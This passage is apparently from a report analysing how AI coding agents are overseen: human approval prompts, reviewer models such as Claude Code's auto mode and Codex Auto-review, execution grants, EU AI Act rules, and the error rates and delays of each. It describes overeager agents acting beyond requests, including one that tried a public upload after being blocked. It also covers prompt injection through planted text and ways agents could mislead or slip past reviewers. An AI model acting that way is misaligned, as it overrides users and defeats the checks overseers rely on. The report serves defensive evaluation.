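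People who saw fewer prompts did not become more careful. The groups also differed in other ways, so the rules may not have caused the difference. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra actions, because an action can go beyond a request without being harmful.

A more selective system decides for each action whether a question is worth asking. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small reviewer model to sort proposed actions into execute, ask and refuse. A reviewer that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" has to treat a payment with no amount in the same way as the theft of a password. Safety Sentry can ask about the payment and refuse the theft. Its training labels used five reasons to ask:

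- A critical detail is missing, such as the amount of a payment.
- It is unclear whether the requester has the authority, perhaps because an approval came second-hand.
- A single action would have serious consequences that are hard to undo.
- The target is ambiguous, as when two files have the same name.
- The action depends on something nobody has checked, such as whether a support ticket is really resolved.

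The model assigns a probability to each of the three decisions. If "refuse" is the most probable, the system refuses. Otherwise it calculates

*q* = *p*(execute) / (*p*(execute) + *p*(ask))

and runs the action if *q* is at least as high as a threshold. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60 for execute, 0.30 for ask and 0.10 for refuse, which makes *q* about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.50, the action runs. With a threshold of 0.68, the system asks first. Operators can thus make the system more cautious without retraining it, and no threshold can turn a refusal into permission. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing service.

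On 1,436 test actions, Safety Sentry made the right decision 91.0% of the time. It asked for approval on roughly 5% of the actions it should have run, and ran roughly 5% of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 72.7% of the time, and its rates for the same two errors were 13.5% and 14.8%, respectively. But Safety Sentry, unlike Claude, had been trained on examples labelled under the same scheme as the test. On an email service that Chen and colleagues left out of the training data, Safety Sentry's accuracy fell to 85.4%, and it asked for approval on 16.5% of the actions it should have run.

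About a third of the test actions warranted asking the person, which is probably a far higher share than in ordinary work. Suppose that only 20 of every 1,000 actions warrant a question and the other 980 are harmless. Even with the 5% error rates, the system would ask the person about 19 of the 20 and 49 of the harmless ones. The person would see 68 prompts instead of 1,000, but would still learn that most of them can be approved without much thought.

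No person answered the questions in the tests, so the results don't show whether asking more selectively leads to better approvals. The model also reads the agent's earlier tool results, which may contain planted text. A developer following AWS's advice would keep fixed rules for the most dangerous actions.

### Running exactly what the person approved

A careful approval is of little use if the harness then runs something different. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. The agent might change the arguments after the person approves them. The arguments might also stay the same while what they refer to changes, as when someone edits a script after it is approved but before it runs. Jing found this second fault in the four-role system, along with approvals that an agent could use twice.

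Each approval should apply to one exact action. In Hossain and colleagues' system, the approval prompt shows the tool, file and recipient from a trusted record of the call instead of the agent's description. If the arguments change after the review, the system checks again.

Exact arguments aren't always enough, because a colleague might add work to one of the three branches while the deletion waits for approval. The harness could record the latest change on each branch when it requests approval, and cancel the approval if any branch has changed since.

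In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a more complete version of this idea. An execution grant is permission to carry out one fully specified action, once, within a limited time. Their worked example begins with a request to transfer at most 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, from a company's account to a recipient called Alice. The request is valid for 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes).

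The agent turns the request into a proposal to send Alice exactly 7,500 USDC, with a maximum fee of 25 units. The agent has to settle every detail before the check begins. The software then compares the proposal with the request and with two policies. A root policy, which ordinary settings can't weaken, caps transfers at 10,000, and an operational policy lowers the cap to 9,000. The software also needs current evidence that Alice is on the list of permitted recipients, that the account has enough money, and that the required people have approved this transfer.

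If everything is in order, the software issues a grant that contains a digital fingerprint of the proposal. Simplified, the final check is:

```
redeem(grant, action, now):
    as one indivisible step:
        if grant.state is not "issued":                      deny
        if fingerprint(action) differs from the grant's:     deny
        if now is outside the grant's valid period:          deny
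        if the policies, evidence or context have changed:   deny
        set grant.state to "consumed"
        run the action
```

If the agent changes the recipient from Alice to Bob, the fingerprint no longer matches and the transfer fails. It also fails if the agent attempts it after the deadline or after somebody has revoked the grant. A second attempt fails because the first changed the grant's state to "consumed".

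The step has to be indivisible because two requests might otherwise both find the state "issued" before either changes it, and the company would pay twice. Wu and colleagues tested this in 100 trials, each with 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant, and exactly one attempt succeeded in each trial. In another 100 trials, one request tried to use a grant while another tried to revoke it, and every trial ended in a valid state.

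These tests used a simulated transfer and a grant store in one program's memory. With a real bank, the payment happens on another organisation's computers, which makes it much harder to make the payment and mark the grant as used in a single step. If the software crashed between the two, the grant could be marked as used without a payment being made, or could still work after the payment had gone through.

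The checks are also very strict. In the example, the approved context includes the version number of the account's ledger. In a busy account, an unrelated payment would presumably change that number and invalidate every grant still waiting. People would then have to approve the same transfers again, which might make approval fatigue worse. A developer could include only the facts that matter to the transfer, such as whether the balance is still sufficient, but would then have to identify all of them.

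Wu and colleagues don't claim that a grant proves the request reflected what the person wanted, or that the evidence was true. An agent with another way to move money could bypass the grant system. If an inattentive approver accepts a transfer to the wrong recipient, the grant doesn't stop the transfer. It only ensures that the transfer happens exactly once and for the approved amount.

Unlike an execution grant, a standing permission covers actions that nobody has seen yet. AWS accepts standing permissions for routine work if each one is revocable and limited to a specific command, form of argument or resource. It advises against permissions that cover every future action of a given type. Claude Code's auto mode temporarily suspends rules that allow a whole interpreter, because those rules would let commands skip the reviewer model.

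### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. These rules apply to an agent only if the Act classifies it as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026.

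As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

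Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. A company could include approval prompts in its oversight, but if its staff approved dangerous requests as often as Anthropic's testers did, it would be hard to call that oversight effective. Companies could test their own reviewers in the same way, using harmless requests that look dangerous. Knowing about automation bias might make reviewers more careful, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether a warning would help.

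The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. But adding a second reviewer doesn't make up for a lack of attention. If two people each stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and made their mistakes independently, together they would stop only about 25%.

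None of these requirements applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I.

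Systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

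## Asking a second model to approve an action

When a policy returns "ask", the harness can send the action to a reviewer model instead of a person for approval. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the model stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released such reviewers in 2026. The reviewers differ in which actions they check and what input they receive.

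### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode sends only some tool calls to its reviewer. Anthropic lets tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because programmers can inspect them through version control. The reviewer handles everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new sub-agents and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. In simplified form:

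```
review(call):
    if a user's rule denies the call:                     deny
    if the tool only reads, or a narrow rule allows it:   allow
    if the call edits a file inside the project:          allow
    if quick_filter(user messages, tool calls) is "no":   allow
    return careful_review(the same input)
```

The quick filter produces a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and is instructed to block when unsure. If it answers "yes", the model reads the same input again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason before deciding. Most calls pass the quick filter, so the slower stage runs only on the few that it flags.

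Both stages work from a long set of instructions. A fixed part explains how to work out what an action would do. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should judge the contents of the script. The user or an administrator can change three other parts: a description of which systems to trust, a list of more than twenty kinds of action to block, and a list of exceptions. By default, the reviewer trusts only the repository the agent is working in. The exceptions cover routine steps such as installing packages that the project already lists.

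The instructions also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block that because the job could belong to someone else.

Sub-agents need two extra checks. Inside a sub-agent, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's message, so a reviewer would treat the whole task as authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before handing it over. When the sub-agent finishes, the reviewer reads its action history and can attach a warning to the results, in case planted text redirected the sub-agent during the task.

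### What the reviewer reads

Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to mislead the reviewer, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved something. It also removes tool results, where planted text usually arrives. If a file tells the agent to upload a password, the reviewer sees the upload, which the user didn't ask for, but not the file.

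When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the agent's explanations and tool results, it got worse at catching overeager actions, possibly because a shorter record is easier to judge. When the reviewer saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

Without the tool results, the reviewer can't answer some questions. For example, if the agent deletes "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. The provenance rules in FORGE depend on this kind of information.

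The design also gives the user's messages a lot of weight. *Ajar* (2026) tested which calls auto mode would allow by instructing the agent to propose particular ones. Auto mode allowed only some of the calls when the instruction was in the system prompt, but it allowed every call presented when the instruction was in the user's message. That is sensible if a person typed the message. But some developers write software that automatically pastes bug reports or emails into the user's message, and that text would presumably carry the user's authority too.

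### Code that the command runs

A command can look harmless even when the code it runs does damage. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally removes old build files and recompiles the program. A file in the project determines what `make clean` deletes, which might be only the build folder or might be the source code and its whole history.

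One test of reviewers used 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command but a safe version of the tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for the same agent without any approval. This small gap is hard to interpret because the reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Anthropic's model, and the runs without approval used a different harness.

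Caper runs a command before the reviewer model decides whether to allow it. It saves a copy of the agent's container (an isolated environment on the machine), then runs the command in the container without network access. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted, and gives the reviewer a short report. If the reviewer allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and sends the agent the reason.

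To find out what the report contributed, the researchers gave one reviewer model different information:

| What the reviewer had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Effects predicted by a model as well | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Effects observed by running the command as well | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without evidence, the reviewer could catch most of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless tasks. Giving it predicted effects reduced the harm further but did not reduce false alarms. The reviewer could distinguish harmful tasks from their harmless twins only when it was given the observed effects.

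All the harm in the benchmark is hidden inside tools, which favours Caper. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, replacing auto mode's own reviewer in Claude Code with Caper cut the harmful share from 14.8% to 10.0%, a smaller but still useful gain. Running a command first also works only for effects the container can hold and undo. For the branch deletion, the report would show only a failed attempt to connect to the team's server. Neither benchmark included an attacker who knew about Caper and adapted to it.

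*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the reviewer model in the code editor Cursor. The reviewer can open files before it decides whether to approve an action, so when an agent proposes `python script.py`, the reviewer can read the script. Reading files doesn't help much with a compiled program, and it exposes the reviewer to any instructions planted in those files.

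### Error rates at launch

Anthropic published these results for auto mode in March 2026:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the filter has flagged, so it can't catch any harmful ones that the filter missed. It can reduce false alarms by releasing safe actions, but it adds misses whenever it releases harmful ones.

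The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary use, and the least certain. The reviewer missed nine of 52 dangerous actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which a reviewer might also find harder to catch.

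In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

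When dangerous actions are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. With both stages, the reviewer would block about 8 of them and miss 2. It would also block 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. So about five of every six blocks would be mistakes.

In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

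*p*(1 − *m*) / (*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With 10 dangerous actions in 10,000 this comes to 17%. With 100 it would be 68%, and with just one it would be 2%.

The same example shows why Anthropic accepted more misses in the second stage. The quick filter alone would raise about 850 false alarms per 10,000 actions. The second stage removes about 810 of them but lets through about one more dangerous action. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage the extra action could do. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on important infrastructure.

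The base rate also affects how to interpret customer reports. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a denial, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is useful. But with a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one denial. We can't tell from the Gusto figure how many of the denials were correct.

### Harder tests and later changes

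In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode on requests that were clear about the goal but vague about the target, the scope or the risk. They wrote 128 prompts about running software systems and judged 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones.

Part of the problem was coverage, since 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the reviewer. Of the 160 actions that did reach it, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Applying the formula for a whole system's miss rate, 1 − *c*(1 − *m*), to these figures implies that about 64% of dangerous actions reached the reviewer. It would have missed most of the dangerous actions even if all of them had reached it.

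Ji and colleagues say that 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work, because the prompts were deliberately ambiguous. But overeager agents do their damage when requests are vague, and "clean up old branches" would fit well among the 128 prompts. The coverage result may matter more, because it doesn't depend on how well the reviewer judges. Auto mode treats edits inside a project as easy to reverse, which is wrong when a file in the project controls something outside it.

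Anthropic later expanded the reviewer's input to include whether a repository is public or private before the agent sends code there, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Anthropic also created a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that auto mode should never approve, even at the user's request. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

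Some of these changes came from a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some that the reviewer missed. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

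Across both sets of attacks, including the ones Anthropic had worked with, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the unseen set also started at 12%, the two changes would bring it to nearly 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%), so the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. The August article has no new miss rate for real overeager actions, so the 17% from March is still the only published one.

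### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without network access. It has to ask for approval to do anything else. Auto-review sends that request to a second Codex agent instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this kind of review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox handled 9,280 actions, and a second model reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three. Most of the reduction in risk and effort comes from the sandbox, which left only about 7% of actions to review.

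The reviewer denied these shares of dangerous cases in OpenAI's tests:

| Test | Denied |
|---|---|
| Invented overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| The same, with destructive deletions and data tampering added | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | 96.1% |

The MonitoringBench figure counts a whole run as caught if the reviewer would have denied any action in it, which is easier than catching each dangerous action. Trębacz and colleagues say the drop from 99.3% to 90.2% came mostly from the reviewer allowing cases it considered minor, and that researchers often agreed.

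OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Users sometimes approve dangerous requests, so a few of the denials in the other 0.9% may have been correct rather than false alarms.

OpenAI's reviewer reads far more than auto mode's does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. The tool results let it find out where "job abc123" came from, but they can also expose it to planted text. The two companies tested on different actions, so their figures don't show which choice is better.

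Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They also acknowledge that an agent hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. For example, an agent needs no permission to overwrite a source file in its working folder. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because, with its default sandbox, most of the harms in Caper's benchmarks would never have reached the reviewer.

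OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox when the reviewer gets too many routine requests, for instance by adding a folder the agent regularly needs. It also warns against rules that allow every command starting with `python`, for the same reason that auto mode suspends such rules.

### Google's plain-language policies

*Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released a preview of its semantic governance policies on 20 November 2026. The policies are meant for companies that run many agents. *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, from UMass Amherst, traces the design to academic work by Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai.

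Google Cloud's *Overview* describes a gateway between an agent and its model. The gateway holds the model's response before the agent receives it and sends any proposed tool calls to a policy engine. There, a language model checks whether each call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the company's rules, which administrators write in ordinary English. A call must pass both checks. Because every tool call starts as a model response, this gateway also covers local tools, which a gateway in front of tool servers would miss.

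One of Google's examples is a rule against automatic refunds of more than $75. If a customer asks for an $89 refund, the engine rejects the call. This is an odd use for a language model, because a line of ordinary code could compare the two numbers without error. Plain-language rules make more sense where the condition needs interpretation. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another Google example, in which a finance team's agent may send unreleased results only to company addresses, whatever reason the requester gives. An email to an outside investor breaks that rule. If hidden text in a planning document tells the agent to delete some drafts, the call fails the first question, which is whether the user asked for the action.

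The engine can use only the facts it receives. To apply a rule about what may happen before an earnings release, for example, it needs the release date. Deepti Sehrawat, an engineer at Google, recommends putting such facts in the agent's system prompt. She also warns that verdicts may vary between runs. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a dry-run mode, in which the engine records its verdicts and reasons but blocks nothing, so that a company can correct its rules before they affect anyone.

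The engine doesn't support streaming, where a model sends its answer piece by piece. An agent that streams gets either an error or no verdict, so companies have to configure their agents to wait for the complete response. Google hasn't yet published error rates. Faisal reports that Google plans to test the engine on AgentDojo, the benchmark researchers have already used to test FORGE, Progent and ActGov.

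### After a denial

When the reviewer denies an action in auto mode, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. This is because stopping the agent at every false alarm would be very disruptive. In one internal case, an agent that failed to upload a report to a company drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer denied this, and auto mode prompted the user to decide what to do next.

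OpenAI handles denials in much the same way and finds that Codex recovers in more than half of cases. At Cursor, the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once. Google's engine replaces the model's whole response with a denial message. The engine can only allow or deny, so a company that wants a person to decide has to arrange that separately.

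Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. If the reviewer missed 17% of such attempts and each attempt were independent, three tries would succeed about 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The real figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that recognises a danger once will usually recognise it again. Still, both companies limit repeated denials:

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
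|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Denials in total | 20 in a session | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| What happens then | A person takes over approvals, or the process ends if nobody is there | The harness interrupts the agent's turn |

The second limit is necessary because, at least in Codex, any result other than a denial resets the first count. An agent whose denials are spread among routine requests might never reach three in a row.

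Users of OpenAI's Codex can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of the exact same action. The retry still goes to the reviewer along with the user's approval, and the reviewer can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Codex reports timeouts to the agent separately from denials, so that the agent doesn't treat a slow review as evidence that the action is dangerous.

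### Flagged sessions in ordinary use

Anthropic compared real sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions with auto mode. The comparison included only accounts that let Anthropic use their data, and the percentages are not rates for all sessions.

The harmful share of flagged sessions could differ between the two modes even if they are equally safe, because the flags may work differently in each. Suppose that each mode had 20 harmful sessions in every 10,000, and that the safety systems flagged all of them. If the systems also flagged about 300 harmless manual sessions and about 810 harmless auto mode sessions per 10,000, then 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions would be harmful. Anything that led the systems to flag more harmless auto mode sessions, perhaps the denials themselves,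 could have this effect.

Users also chose their own mode, which would favour auto mode if they kept manual approval for riskier work. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives each one more chances to go wrong and would make auto mode look worse than it is. The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested, though Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it compared. A better comparison would assign users to a mode at random and count harm across all their sessions.

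### How much the reviewer adds against prompt injection

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to try prompt injections on Claude Code and Codex. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attacks that would have stolen data or money in real use. They tested each agent with and without its reviewer.

| Agent | Successful attacks without reviewer | Successful attacks with reviewer |
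|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero result is very weak evidence about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own and the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. If the 0.09% covers the same three models as the zero, it amounts to about two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts. Apollo's exercise is better evidence about the reviewer, because Apollo put the dangerous actions into the record itself and didn't need an attack on the agent to succeed.

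The protection made a much larger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting successful attacks by about 69%. The sandbox may account for some of that reduction, since the mode without the reviewer removes the sandbox too. About 31% of the attacks that would have worked still did, although OpenAI's own tests measured a miss rate of 0.7% for the main kinds of injection. The published totals don't show whether the reviewer did much worse on these attacks or whether nearly a third of them never reached it because the agent's actions didn't require approval.

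The comparison between the two companies' models is less reliable. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against an older Claude model, used its own browser tools instead of either company's, and tested versions from July. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Even for Claude, where no attack succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4% if all 720 attempts against one model were independent. But the ten runs of each scenario resemble each other, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of the result. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a security researcher later in August reported attacks from outside the 72 scenarios that worked against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three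 or four of every five attempts.

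## Whether access decisions can keep pace with agents

An agent usually waits while its action is checked, so slow checks slow it down. The length of the wait depends on what has to be decided. In the branch example, a rule against deleting remote branches takes almost no time to apply, because somebody made the decision when they wrote the rule. If the agent doesn't have access to the team's server, somebody has to grant that access and later withdraw it. If the rules don't settle whether the programmer meant to include the remote branches, a person or a reviewer model has to judge the request.

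Software can apply an existing rule in milliseconds or less. Judging an unclear request takes a model about a second and a person much longer. The time needed to change an agent's access depends on the software and on who has to agree.

### Measured delays

The fastest published checks apply fixed rules. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that verifies which user sent the latest message and checks each tool call against that user's permissions. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) presents a proxy that does a similar job on the developer's own machine. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes checks on proposed changes to cloud infrastructure. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a signed record of what an agent may do, which a cloud service consults before each call.

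Reviewer models are much slower. The table includes Safety Sentry, Meta's Llama Guard 3, and the judge model that *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) uses for unclear cases.

| Check | Delay per decision | What the test timed |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | 0.006–0.030 ms | Policy evaluation |
| AgentWall | 0.2 ms (average) | 14 calls through a proxy on a Mac |
| Sovereign Agentic Loops | 12.4 ms (median) | 10,000 simulated cloud operations |
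| Open Agent Passport, cloud | 53 ms (median) | 1,000 requests, without the trip to the server |
| Open Agent Passport, local | 174 ms (median) | 1,000 requests |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.15 s | Agent steps, on one A40 GPU |
| Agent-Sentry's judge | 1.2 s (average) | Unclear actions, on two newer GPUs |
| Safety Sentry | 1.57 s | Agent steps, on one A40 GPU |
| A GPT-5.5 agent's own step | 3.75 s | The same steps, for comparison |

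These figures come from tests that used different hardware and tasks and timed different work, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Kodathala's gateway is meant to run on a separate machine from the agent, but the 0.03 ms figure appears to leave out the network trip between them. Aravind's 95th percentile, 0.745 ms, is just the slowest of the 14 calls.

Much of a check's time can go to work other than applying rules. Of the Open Agent Passport's 53 ms, about 15 ms goes to evaluating the policy, 20 ms to looking up the passport, 10 ms to signing the decision, and about 8 ms to handling the web request. The local version is slower than the cloud service because each check starts a new Python process. The 53 ms covers only decisions to allow or deny. The specification also includes a verdict that passes the call to a person, but the software had not implemented it as of March 2026.

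A reviewer model's speed can depend more on how much text it writes than on its size. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, twice as many as Safety Sentry, but takes a tenth of the time. It writes about three tokens, enough to label an action safe or unsafe. Safety Sentry writes 78 on average, including a reason and, when it flags an action for approval, a question for the user. Chen and colleagues designed it to give its decision first, so a harness could act without waiting for the rest.

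A fast check can still enforce a bad policy. Uchibeke ran a public contest in which people tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers. With a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. With the same software and the strictest policy, none of 879 did, but that policy gave the agent no capabilities and a transfer limit of $0.

### The average delay per action

Many systems apply rules to every action and send only the unclear ones to something slower. The expected delay per action is then

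*D* = *R* + *uM* + *vH*.

Here *R* is the time the rules take, *u* is the share of all actions sent to a model, and *M* is the time the model takes. Similarly, *v* is the share of all actions sent to a person, and *H* is the time the person takes, including the wait before they notice the request.

Agent-Sentry is a good example because its developers published most of these quantities. A small trained classifier uses what the agent has done so far and where each argument came from to estimate the probability that the action is malicious. The action runs if the probability is below 0.33, and the system blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or above. For actions in between, a second check compares sensitive arguments, such as account numbers, with values from earlier harmless runs and verifies their sources. Actions that remain unclear go to the judge.

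The judge receives 3.1% of decisions and takes 1.2 seconds on each, so it adds about 0.037 seconds (0.031 × 1.2) to the average action. A run has two actions on average, so the judge adds about 0.074 seconds per run, close to the 0.073 seconds Sequeira and Iqbal give. The classifier adds less than 0.01 seconds. Sending every action to the judge would take 2.40 seconds per run.

Sequeira and Iqbal also built a version that replaces the classifier with rules based on 11 hand-written detectors. It sends 31% of decisions to the judge, which raises the delay to 0.74 seconds per run. They calculated these totals from averages and did not time whole runs, so the totals leave out any time spent waiting for the judge to be free.

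The delay also varies widely between runs. If the two actions in a run are independent, about 94% of runs never reach the judge and lose almost no time, while the other 6% wait at least 1.2 seconds. The average delay per action also varied by task, from about 12 ms for banking to 180 ms for shopping. The judge received 1.0% of the banking agent's decisions but 15.0% of the shopping agent's, because a shopping agent often has to use details from product pages that an attacker could have written.

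Agent-Sentry never sends actions to a person for approval, so *v* is zero. Even rare approvals can account for most of the delay when people are slow to respond. If a developer sent one action in a thousand to somebody who answered after ten minutes, that would add 0.6 seconds to the average action, about 16 times as much as the judge adds.

### Sending fewer actions to the slow check

The easiest way to reduce the average delay is to settle more actions with fast checks. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes tiered checks in which hard-coded rules decide most actions, fixed classifiers handle some of the rest, and a language model with a limited budget examines actions that need more context.

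In Agent-Sentry, as in auto mode, the slow check can't catch what the fast one lets through. In the rule-based version, an action that matches none of the rules runs without going to the judge, so an unfamiliar kind of attack could get through. In the version with the classifier, a developer could lower the 0.33 threshold to send more doubtful actions to the judge, which would add 1.2 seconds for each extra action.

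Better data can also make an unclear case simple enough for ordinary code. In He and Yu's system, the agent must give a reason for each change it proposes. If it proposes shutting down a server because the processor is overloaded, the software looks up the processor's current load. If the load is only 15%, the reason is false and the software rejects the change. This comparison takes 2.3 ms, so it presumably relies on structured facts instead of a language model. The comparison would not help decide what a programmer meant by "old branches", because no sensor records that.

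A system also needs a rule for when the slow check is overloaded. Fokou assumes that an attacker may try to overload the checker, and an agent stuck in a loop could do the same by accident. If the harness allows calls the model has no time to review, a flood of requests lets calls run unreviewed. If it denies them, useful work stops. Limiting how often each agent can make calls makes either outcome less likely. In Aravind's test of a limit of 30 calls a minute, AgentWall allowed the first 30 of 35 rapid calls and denied the last five.

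### A fleet of 100 agents

Reviews that barely delay one user can require a lot of staff or hardware across an organisation. Suppose 100 agents each act every 3.75 seconds, the time that Chen and colleagues measured for an agent's step. They would take 1,600 actions a minute. If 7.2% need review, as in OpenAI's illustration of its own use, the organisation must handle about 115 reviews a minute.

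If each review takes a person ten seconds, then

115.2 × 10 / 60 = 19.2,

so the organisation needs about 19 people reviewing without a break. Covering nights as well would take at least three times as many. Safety Sentry takes 1.57 seconds, and the same calculation gives 3.0, or about three copies of the model working in parallel.

Ten seconds is probably too short for a careful decision. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the most informative prompts took a median of 33.2 seconds. At that speed, the fleet would need about 64 reviewers. The calculation also doesn't account for approval fatigue, which would probably be severe in a reviewer making six decisions a minute all day.

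In another respect the calculation is too pessimistic, because it assumes that the agents keep acting at the same rate during reviews. If each agent stops until it has an answer, the agents make fewer requests, and the ten-second reviews would keep about 16 people busy instead of 19. With too few reviewers, the agents would slow down, but the queue would not grow endlessly. Ten people could handle 60 reviews a minute, enough for about 830 actions, so the fleet would run at roughly half speed.

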